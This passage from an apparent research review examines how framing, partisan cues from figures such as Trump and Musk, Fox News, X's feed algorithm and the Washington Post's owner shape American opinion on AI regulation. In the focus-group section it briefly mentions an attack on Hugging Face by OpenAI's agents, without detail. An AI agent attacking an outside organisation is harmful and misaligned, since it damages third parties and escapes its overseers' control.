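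These rankings are compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, because a message can change beliefs and still seem less compelling than another. The method produces only relative scores and has no control group, so it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message had any effect. It also assumes that people know what would make them act, and the gap between promised and actual signatures on Change.org is a reason to doubt that. In focus groups, people who cared about jobs often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem to politics, so the top-scoring theme may produce less political action than its score suggests. The researchers work for organisations that include the Seismic Foundation, and the article is openly meant to build public demand for AI regulation.

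In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tried to make catastrophic AI risk sound plausible to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not name a client or give the number of participants. It describes the rules listed in the safety script as things "we need", which suggests that the work was meant to help a campaign for regulation.

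In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack. According to Engagious, the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" on both sides, and warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like fearmongering.

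The improvement might not all be due to Hugging Face. Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that it is dehumanising, and added an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Without a control group, Engagious can't separate the effects of these changes from each other or from the effects of the news in those weeks. The "techno-optimistic" script did badly, but Engagious describes that script's arguments as weak. Supporters of AI might have written better ones, and the optimistic texts in the randomised experiments improved opinions of AI.

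Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. This may be the most useful result, because campaigners who want those policies may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

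Advice about messages also depends on the adviser's goal. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, the opposite of the grim sequence that Engagious favoured. FrameWorks, which studied 8,255 Americans through interviews, group discussions and survey experiments, wants people to understand how developers can design AI to reduce bias. Alarm may lead people to demand a law but make it harder for them to think about how to build fairer systems.

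### How large the effects are, and whether they divide the parties

The table compares the main randomised experiments. The last column divides each effect by the full range of its scale, so a two-point change on a scale from 0 to 10 would be 20%. The comparison is rough, especially for the yes-or-no question, where a percentage-point change measures how many people switched answers rather than how far anyone's view moved.

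| Experiment | Message | Outcome | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | Optimistic speech | Politicians should intervene (yes or no) | −2.6 points | 3% |
| Battiston and colleagues | Pessimistic speech | Politicians should intervene (yes or no) | +6.7 points | 7% |
| Mock news articles, May 2024 | Risks of AI | AI's effects will be positive (1 to 7) | −0.80 | 13% |
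| Mock news articles, May 2024 | Risks of AI | Federal regulation is important (1 to 7) | +0.21 | 4% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental costs | AI is good for the environment (−100 to 100) | −29.4 | 15% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Environmental costs | Support for stricter regulation (−100 to 100) | +5.4 | 3% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction headlines | AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.25 to +0.28 | 6–7% |
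| Hoes and Gilardi | Extinction headlines | AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.12 to +0.18 | 3–5% |

A single warning moved views on government action by 3% to 7% of the scale. These effects are small for each person but large enough to matter in a close vote if they lasted. However, the only one of these experiments with a later follow-up found that they had disappeared. Repeating the warning might sustain the effects, and rival messages would probably weaken them, although the balanced speech still raised demand for intervention.

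When people on the left and right read the same message about AI, their views seem to move in the same direction. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in effects by political ideology, in a sample large enough to detect a large one. The Hugging Face story worked on both liberals and conservatives, though this evidence comes from focus groups and is limited. Existential risk messages ranked low with nearly everyone. The exceptions involve particular subjects or sources, such as Trump voters' interest in weapons and conservatives' indifference to warnings from AI executives. Experiments that vary the speaker are a better test of that indifference.

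AI could become a partisan issue even if Republicans and Democrats are equally easy to persuade, as long as each side hears different messages. Among Americans in the 2024 experiment, the optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention by 5.7 points and the pessimistic speech raised it by 6.3. If Republicans had heard only the optimistic speech and Democrats only the pessimistic one, a gap of 12 points would have opened between them. The real gap would probably be smaller, because audiences are less separate than that and conservative media carry plenty of hostility to AI.

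## Experiments that change who delivers the message

The largest experiment on AI messages used a fictitious politician with no party. Real statements about AI come from people many listeners already admire or dislike, so listeners may respond to the speaker as much as to the argument. To isolate the effect of an elite cue, researchers keep the policy the same and vary what they tell people about who backs it. They might describe a law that requires government tests of new AI models, tell one random group that Trump supports it, tell another that he opposes it, and not mention him to a third. Everyone judges the same law, so any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance comes from the information about Trump.

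Researchers have run many experiments of this kind on subjects such as immigration and trade, but hardly any on AI. Those experiments show how party leaders can change opinion, but applying the results to AI involves some guesswork.

### When supporters follow their leader

Trump suits this research unusually well because he has taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, so researchers can plausibly attribute either to him. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (Barber and Pope, 2023) builds on an experiment the pair published in 2019, in which Republicans became more liberal on a policy when they read that Trump held the liberal position, and more conservative when they read that he held the conservative one. Even strong ideologues followed him. The evidence that Democrats followed Obama in the same way was weaker.

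Barber and Pope then tested whether people follow a leader less on issues they care about. A few weeks before the November 2018 elections, 978 people rated how much they cared about 20 issues. Just after the elections, the same people answered a policy question on each issue. Barber and Pope attributed the liberal position to Trump in about a third of the questions, chosen at random, attributed the conservative position to him in another third, and didn't mention him in the rest. Support for the liberal policy counted as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. The table shows how far each cue moved Republicans, with positive numbers for movement in a liberal direction.

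| What Republicans read | Cared "not at all" about the issue | Cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Trump holds the liberal position | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| Trump holds the conservative position | −0.06 | −0.18 |

Republicans who cared a lot about an issue followed Trump less when he went against conservative tradition and more when he kept to it. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence that he influences Republicans at all. The margins of error overlap in both rows, and only 3% of all respondents' ratings were "not at all", so the middle column depends heavily on the statistical model. Barber and Pope also can't tell whether Republicans were following Trump or their party, since he leads it.

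Applying this to AI requires knowing which position on AI is the conservative one. If it is opposing regulation, Trump's attacks on AI rules should work best on the Republicans who care most about AI. But some Republicans see AI companies as a rich elite that threatens workers, and they could consider it conservative to restrain those companies. Trump would have a harder time persuading these Republicans if they cared about the issue.

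A leader's name seems to matter less when people also hear an argument. Around the 2020 election, Afrouzi and colleagues compared presidents with an actor, using both a pro-immigrant and an anti-immigrant speech by each president. Some participants instead heard one of the presidents pardon a Thanksgiving turkey, and the researchers found no sign that simply hearing him changed opinions on immigration.

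The presidents' speeches on immigration moved the beliefs of both parties' supporters by roughly 2% to 8% in the direction of the speech. In nearly all cases, the words produced most of the effect. The speaker's identity added to it only when a president argued against his party's usual position to his own supporters, such as when Trump spoke in favour of immigrants to Republicans. It then accounted for 44% to 60% of the change.

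Afrouzi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a speaker's extra influence depends on how unexpected the message is, multiplied by how reliable the listener finds the speaker, so a speaker adds almost nothing if either is close to zero. By that reasoning, Trump could move Republicans further by endorsing strict AI rules than by calling AI risk a hoax, which is roughly what they would expect from him. Warnings from AI executives are unexpected because they could hurt the executives' businesses, but the model predicts that they will still fail with listeners who distrust the executives. That might explain why warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei didn't convince the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups.

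The comparison with an actor probably understates the speaker's influence a little, because participants knew that the actor was reading a presidential speech, and some must have guessed whose it was.

Barber and Pope found that conservative cues from Trump moved Republicans somewhat, but in the immigration experiment his voice added nothing to the effect of a conservative speech. One likely reason is that Barber and Pope's respondents read a position without any argument for it, so they had little besides Trump's name to judge it by. His "HOAX" posts about AI are short and contain little argument, so they resemble the bare positions more than the speeches.

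Trump also appears to have more influence than other Republicans. In a randomised test by Politico and the polling firm Public First, the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that he endorsed, according to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. His endorsement raised support more than endorsements from Republican lawmakers did, on some measures by more than twice as much. The comparison between Trump and the lawmakers is more useful than the $65 figure, because people say they would pay more when they don't actually have to.

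### When people reject the other side

A politician can also influence people who dislike him. WJBC reported that in the same Politico test, anti-Trump voters would give up $33 a month to oppose Trump's agenda. Ma and Miles (2025) varied what respondents read about the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support for the agreement fell when respondents read that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it.

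People can react in the same way to scientific advice. Under both Trump and Joe Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended spraying citrus trees with antibiotics as safe, relying on the same evidence each time. This allowed Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, to show most of their 5,566 participants identical scientific arguments, changing only which president's administration had made them.

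All the participants were Democrats. Among those who read about Biden's EPA, 28.6% wanted spraying to remain legal, compared with 21.1% of those who read about Trump's, a difference of 7.5 percentage points, or 26% in relative terms. The Trump group also trusted the EPA's evaluation less. When participants could share a $1 bonus with an organisation that opposes the spraying, the Trump group gave 39.4% of it and the Biden group 34.3%. But in a separate survey that began three days later, the two groups were willing to pay about the same for orange juice, so distrust of the EPA didn't clearly change what people would buy.

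The information about spraying affected support more than which president was named. In a control group that read about spraying but not about its possible risks or the EPA's defence of it, 46.9% wanted it to remain legal. Reading about the risks, followed by reassurance from Biden's EPA, lowered support by 18 points. Naming Trump instead of Biden lowered it further, by less than half that amount.

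This result helps explain why more Democrats came to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI after Trump returned to office. It shows that a change of president can make Democrats trust the same experts less, even when the evidence is identical. But it doesn't show that Republicans would react the same way to a Democratic president, or that Democrats would distrust the EPA under any Republican president, since they may have objected to Trump's environmental record in particular.

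Government tests of AI models could run into the same problem. Large majorities of both parties supported such tests when a survey described them without naming a president, but people often hear about regulation alongside the president's administration. Burnitt and colleagues found that when American television news programmes mentioned a regulation by an expert agency between 2009 and 2024, they also mentioned the administration within the same 15 seconds in 37% of cases.

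### The missing experiment on AI

Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, describe the experiment closest to what is needed. In a representative US survey, they randomly varied both the content and the source of messages about AI. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs and the social effects of language models. This design should show whether, for example, a warning about jobs works better from one source than from another. They also registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. However, their abstract gives no results, so it is not yet evidence either way on whether the source matters.

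No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to be told that Trump, Musk, Altman or Amodei supports or opposes an AI rule. This is the largest gap in the evidence on billionaires' influence over public opinion.

Brodeur and colleagues found that messages from scientists and journalists had similar effects. This is weak evidence about the effects of messages from Trump or Musk, because respondents had no strong reason to love or hate an unnamed scientist.

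Ordinary surveys can't fill the gap because they can show that party leaders and supporters agree, but not who influenced whom. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour four kinds of intervention in what AI systems produce, including measures for safety and against bias. These preferences match what leaders of those parties say.

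Cremaschi and colleagues conclude that Germans don't simply follow partisan cues on AI regulation. They treat people's views on whether the EU's planned rules were adequate as a sign of independent judgement. But few people read EU legislation, and a voter who thought the rules were inadequate could easily have got that view from a party leader.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could take one proposal, such as compulsory testing before release, and randomly assign respondents to read that Trump, Musk or Amodei supports it, or to read it with no name attached. The claims of support would have to be true to avoid deceiving respondents. Researchers would also have to explain who Amodei is to people who have never heard of him, and describing him as the head of an AI company could itself change their answers. A second survey some weeks later would show whether any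 effect lasted.

### Why the Pope's words beat Andreessen's

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, come close to such a test because they used statements by real public figures. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation that opposes preemption. Respondents read five statements in random order, without seeing who had made them, and said whether they agreed.

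| Speaker, whose name respondents did not see | Main point of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI harms working people and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring huge gains through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
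| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo and Senator Hawley than with those by the investor Andreessen. Respondents never saw the speakers' names, so the names couldn't have influenced their answers, and the result isn't evidence that the Pope and Hawley are more persuasive than Andreessen.

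The survey doesn't isolate the effect of particular words either, because some statements are much harder to accept than others. Almost anyone, including people who want no new laws, can accept that engineers should think about right and wrong. Agreeing with Andreessen meant accepting that AI is probably more important than electricity, that nobody should fear its development and that developing it is a duty. A person who likes AI might still reject one of those claims. The survey is therefore better evidence that sweeping praise of AI has limited appeal than that Americans prefer regulation to growth.

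Adding the names could have changed the results. Between 37% and 44% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with the statements by Altman, Sacks and Andreessen, and a familiar name might have swayed some of them either way. Learning that Sacks had worked for Trump might have made Republicans more likely to agree with his statement and Democrats less likely to.

In a randomised experiment, Toscano and Stone also asked each respondent about one imaginary candidate for the 2026 elections, either a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions on AI. Supporters of both parties responded well to candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who wanted to limit state AI laws lost support among voters of both parties. In Democratic-leaning states, though, Republican voters favoured such candidates,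 which is hard to reconcile with Toscano and Stone's claim that no pro-AI position wins votes.

This experiment shows how a politician's position on AI affects people's opinion of that politician. An elite-cue experiment would instead test whether people change their views on AI when they learn what a politician thinks. A Politico poll also measured support for candidates, and likewise found that backing from groups that want looser AI regulation hurt them on balance. Neither result rules out that Trump influences people's views on AI policy. Toscano and Stone did not tell respondents that he supports preemption, and Republicans who rejected an imaginary candidate's plan might be more forgiving of the president's.

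### The open letters of 2023

The best-known attempts by technology figures to change opinion on AI risk were two public appeals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Musk was among those who signed. In May Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

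Both appeals received wide press coverage, but there is little sign that they created lasting public demand for regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both appeals. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, a steady share of about 60% of people worried about losing control of AI. But in a five-country survey in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems.

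Search data are a rough measure of political demand. People can support a law without looking it up, and search indices usually show popularity relative to a peak, so one large spike makes earlier interest look tiny. Pew's surveys are consistent with the appeals having had a larger effect, because both came during the sharp rise in concern about AI that followed ChatGPT's release. It is impossible to tell how much of that rise, if any, the appeals caused.

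Trippenbach and colleagues blame the message for the weak response. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. The messengers may also have contributed. In the same five-country survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. A warning from people who kept building the technology could seem insincere, or even work as an advertisement for its power.

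Both appeals came with well-known signatures attached, so the public's response can't show whether the names helped or hurt.

The appeals may have influenced officials more than voters. Legislators can act on an expert warning even if few of their constituents have searched for it, so weak public demand wouldn't show that the signatories had failed.

### The comparison with climate change

Climate change is the closest precedent for a technical risk that became a partisan issue. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) reports that Republicans and Democrats responded similarly when the issue first attracted political attention about 30 years ago. The present agreement on AI may therefore not last.

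Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democratic leaders unintentionally helped to drive Republicans away from climate science. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage, and found that Republican scepticism tended to change along with party leaders' messages in the news, especially those from Democrats. Because the scepticism and the messages could both have been responses to the same events, they also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans to test whether party cues could cause such changes. They conclude that many Republicans were reacting against Democrats as well as following their own party.

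Not every belief about science follows leaders in this way. Conservatives are more likely than liberals to doubt both climate change and evolution, but *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that political messages affected only the doubts about climate change. Conservatives who followed more political news were more sceptical about climate change but no more sceptical about evolution. Views on evolution often come from religion, which people learn long before they follow politics. Most people lack an equally deep source of opinions on climate science, and *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that they turn to party cues because the subject is hard to judge for themselves.

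AI resembles climate change more than evolution in this respect. Hardly anyone can judge whether a new model might escape human control, so most people rely on what others tell them. But about half of American adults use chatbots, and many can see what AI is doing to their own work. Party leaders should therefore find it harder to change opinions about AI's effect on jobs than about extinction or the technical details of regulation.

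The comparison fails most clearly where it matters most for elite cues. On climate, the parties' leaders eventually took opposite sides. On AI, leaders in the same party contradict one another:

- Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes Trump's efforts to override state AI laws, and the Trump administration has told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposes an AI safety bill there, according to Politico.
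- In Illinois, Republicans joined Democrats in passing a bill that could make AI developers more accountable. The vote was nearly unanimous despite a threat from Trump, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- Democrats have disagreed too. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that fellow Democrats had written and passed.

Supporters find it difficult to follow their party when it sends mixed signals. Barber and Pope cite earlier research in which party cues had less effect when information from within the party conflicted. Many Americans also see little difference between the parties on AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Harris would have regulated AI about as well as Trump. State legislators had no established party line to follow when they first took up AI policy, which *How new issues become polarized*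 gives as one reason for their early bipartisan support.

Disagreement among Republican leaders may protect the consensus less than it appears to, because some leaders have more influence than others. If Trump's endorsement counts for about twice as much as a Republican lawmaker's, he could outweigh Hawley and DeSantis with many voters. But he hasn't obviously done so yet, since more than half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast in late September 2026, after he had called the danger a hoax.

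Democrats' reaction to Trump could also make the politics of AI resemble those of climate change. Climate scepticism grew among Republicans partly in response to Democratic leaders, and opposition to AI may be growing among Democrats partly in response to Trump and Musk. The timing of the parties' reversal in Jones's survey fits that explanation but does not prove it. If the explanation is right, Trump's attacks on AI regulation could increase Democrats' support for regulation even if they persuade few Republicans. Similarly, Democratic leaders could put off Republicans who already agree with them by making AI safety a party cause.

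## Effects of partisan television, X's feed and newspaper owners

Outside experiments, people choose their own channels and feeds and may stay with them for years. Field studies of television and social media show that both can change political opinions, usually by small amounts, but they covered elections, the pandemic or Ukraine rather than AI. Research on AI news still relies mostly on surveys and survey experiments, judging by *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes.

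### Fox News's place in the channel list

Americans watch a cable channel more when its number is low. When Fox News and MSNBC launched in the mid-1990s, local cable systems were upgrading their equipment and adding many channels, and they often gave new ones the next free number. Fox could therefore be channel 25 in one town and 65 in another for reasons unrelated to either town's politics. This variation helps researchers separate a channel's effect on viewers from self-selection.

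Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used these accidents of channel numbering to measure Fox's effect on presidential elections. Where Fox's channel number was one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. This raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among the people who watched more because of the channel number. The estimate for MSNBC was close to zero but very imprecise. MSNBC had no obvious slant until about 2006, which may be part of the reason.

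The method would fail if cable companies had given Fox lower channel numbers in conservative towns. Martin and Yurukoglu found that Fox's channel number did not predict how counties had voted in 1996, before Fox was available in most of them, or how much their residents had given to Republican candidates that year. Fox's number on the local cable system also had no relation to how much local satellite subscribers, who all see the same national list of channels, watched it, so the number probably didn't reflect local taste.

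Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how viewers choose channels and how their ideology changes as they watch. It implies that without Fox on cable, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because Fox gained viewers and moved further right. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the 0.3-point estimate. *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2021) extended the period to 2020 and also found that Fox had helped Republican candidates.

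The model also estimates that Fox would have attracted a larger audience with a much more centrist slant, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the channel only tells viewers what they want to hear. But these studies measure votes, and many people who vote Republican also want strict AI rules.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN, its more liberal rival (Lempinen 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN or MSNBC (Picot, *Priority Theme Spotlight*). From 763 people who were willing to switch, they randomly chose 304 and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings for four weeks, and they made no offer to the other 459 (Yale Alumni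 Magazine, *Changing the channel*).

The participants seemed hard to persuade. They reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Broockman and Kalla paid only those who passed surprise quizzes about CNN's programmes. The paid group watched about 5.8 hours of CNN a week and got an average of 12.4 of 15 questions right.

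Compared with the unpaid group, the people who switched were:

- 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States;
- 7 points more likely to support voting by mail;
- 13 points less likely to agree that many more police would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Joe Biden won.

They also rated Trump about three points lower on a "feeling thermometer". They did not change party, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how they voted in 2020. Their attitudes to race, climate change and policing stayed much the same. A month of CNN therefore changed their beliefs about current events more than their broader political outlook.

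Switching from Fox to CNN also changed which issues viewers thought were important, an effect called agenda-setting. Fox had concentrated on racial protests and CNN on the pandemic and election security, and the people who switched came to rate Fox's main subjects as less important. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to "partisan coverage filtering", in which an outlet reports what suits its side and leaves out what doesn't. CNN does this too, and Kalla noted that Fox gave about fifteen times as much coverage as CNN to the Abraham Accords, a diplomatic success for Trump.

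Two months after the payments stopped, most participants had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions, according to Lempinen, though Kalla described the later data as inconclusive. The new opinions may have been shallow, or Fox's coverage may have replaced them. If Fox's coverage replaced them, the experiment shows how much regularly watching one channel helps keep opinions in place. A television channel that covered AI every week could then have a lasting effect, even though the effects of a single speech had vanished after two months.

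Filtering is probably the most plausible way for television to divide opinion on AI. If one network covered incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which persuaded both liberals and conservatives in Engagious's focus groups, and its rival ignored them, their viewers would come to disagree about how dangerous AI is, even if neither network took a position on regulation. But the climate result is a reason not to assume this happens. Opinions moved on subjects that CNN covered heavily that month, according to *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the published study, and AI may get too little airtime for filtering to have much effect.

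Partisan television also has a limited audience. In *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) used viewing records to estimate that about 15% of Americans watch more than eight hours of it a month. They argue that some of these viewers watch for reasons unrelated to politics and do not fully share the channel's views, so they may be easier to persuade than the devoted Fox viewers of 2020.

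### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Users of X can choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed shows posts from accounts they follow, newest first. The "For you" feed, which is the default, uses an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some and add others from accounts the user does not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested what the choice does to political opinions, without any help from X:

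1. In July 2023 they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, through the polling company YouGov, and asked which feed they used. For 76% it was the algorithmic feed and for 24% the chronological one.
2. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a small sum to stay on it for about seven weeks.
3. In late August and September, 4,965 people completed a second survey about their policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. About 85% said that they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.
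4. Several hundred people also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, and 2,387 let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

This amounted to two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, some stayed on it and others had the algorithm turned on. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, some kept it and others had the algorithm turned off. The table gives the effect of each change in standard deviations. In the first four rows, a positive number means more conservative opinions.

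| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| All views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Investigations into Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Turning it off for a different group did not move opinions the other way, and that estimate is precise enough to rule out an opposite shift of the same size. Nobody in the study had the algorithm turned on for seven weeks and then off again.

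An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small. If people were ranked from most liberal to most conservative and their opinions followed a bell curve, it would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The changes were easier to see on single questions. For example, 25% of people switched to the algorithm considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Many people have used X for much longer than the study's seven weeks, but the study can't show whether the effect would keep growing.

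### Why turning it off changed nothing

The recorded feeds suggest an explanation. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts than the chronological feed. It also contained 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

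Someone who has used the algorithm for years has probably followed such accounts already. Turning it off leaves the accounts in place, so the person has little reason to change their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that people who choose the chronological feed differ in personality from those who accept the default and react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits didn't change the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for unrecorded traits such as a desire for control.

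The same explanation could account for an earlier result from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. This agrees with the X study's result for turning the algorithm off (right-hand column), but the Meta experiment did not test turning it on (left-hand column). Many people nevertheless took it as evidence that feed algorithms don't matter much politically. Facebook in 2020 was also a different platform from X, with a different owner, so turning an algorithm on there might not have had the same effect.

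Neither change on X affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. Party identity changes slowly, whereas people can revise their view of a court case in a few weeks. The feed could still open a gap between the parties' positions, without changing anyone's party, if it shifts the views of only one party's supporters. Its effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

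In another field experiment, reported in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Those who could earn $20 for each fortnightly quiz watched the most. Around the election, their policy views were about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people paid to follow creators who avoided politics. Part of that difference arose because the second group became more conservative, probably from spending more time on platforms where right-leaning content was doing well.

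Some of the progressive creators mostly made videos about subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally explained a policy. They changed policy views about as much as the openly political creators, with far fewer political videos, and their followers found them more trustworthy. By that logic, a remark about AI from a host like Joe Rogan, whose listeners tune in for many other subjects, might persuade more people than the same remark from a political commentator. However, the creators' political videos covered subjects such as climate change and public health. People who ran the programme behind many of those videos also helped to design the study, although they had no access to the data.

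### What the X study leaves open about Musk and AI

Gauthier and colleagues did not ask about AI, and the direction of any effect on AI opinion is hard to guess. A more conservative view on immigration or crime is fairly clear, but a user who follows more conservative accounts might find Andreessen's enthusiasm for AI, Bannon's hostility to it, or both.

Suppose the algorithm made Republicans on X five points less likely to say that AI is developing too fast, similar to the change on the Trump investigations. About 21% of American adults use X, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). If Republicans use it at that rate, the share of all Republicans who say this would fall by about one point, compared with the 22-point gap between the parties in the AP-NORC poll. X could have more influence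 than this rough estimate suggests because journalists and politicians use it heavily and spread its arguments elsewhere, as the philosopher Belén Laspra points out in the same article.

The study also doesn't show that Musk intended the effect. It took place more than six months after he bought the platform, then called Twitter, and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Earlier researchers had found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, under different owners. An algorithm designed to hold attention could do this without anyone intending it. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so if conservative activists attracted the most reactions in 2023, the algorithm would have spread their posts for that reason. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented on the study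 for Science Media Centre Spain, favours this explanation. The study doesn't rule out intent either, since X can change its algorithm at any time without telling researchers.

Later audits, conducted after Musk had become openly partisan, found the same lean. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), researchers ran 120 automated accounts on X for six weeks during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Accounts that followed nobody and had no political leaning received mostly right-leaning political recommendations. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that politicians from Alternative for Germany wrote 15.2% of the posts by the politicians it tracked, but 37.9% of those that appeared in the "For you" feed. Posts by Musk, who supported the party, appeared more often than those from any other account.

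That makes Musk's views on AI hard for X users to avoid, whether the cause is his enormous following or a decision inside the company. But the audits used automated accounts to record what the feed displays, so they can't measure whether it changes people's opinions. Some users who see Musk constantly may even turn against what he supports, as Jones suggested Democrats might have done with AI.

### Jeff Bezos and the *Washington Post*

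A newspaper owner can influence content more simply, by telling the editors what to publish. On 26 February 2025 Bezos announced that the *Post*'s opinion section would defend "personal liberties and free markets" every day and leave opposing views "to be published by others". Nieman Lab's *Jeff Bezos declares opinions questioning "free markets" no longer welcome* (2025) prints the announcement and notes that American newspaper owners have always had the last word on their opinion pages. Bezos did not mention AI, but an editor could easily take an argument for strict AI regulation as an argument against free markets.

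Bezos also has a direct interest in AI as Amazon's largest shareholder. The company's cloud computing business owns or leases hundreds of data centres and is spending about $60 billion on new ones in four states, according to Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers*. Paul Farhi, the former *Post* reporter who wrote the article, looked through six months of the paper's opinion pieces up to June 2026 and found no editorial or column that opposed building data centres.

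Many of the pieces in favour did not mention Bezos's stake. Folkenflik (2025) had reported similar omissions the previous October in NPR's *'Washington Post' editorials omit a key disclosure*. The table lists examples from both articles. The ballroom is unrelated to AI, but it is the only case where the Post later added the missing information.

| Date | Opinion piece | Business interest | Disclosure |
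|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Editorial praising small nuclear reactors | Amazon part-owns a reactor company that is meant to power its data centres | None |
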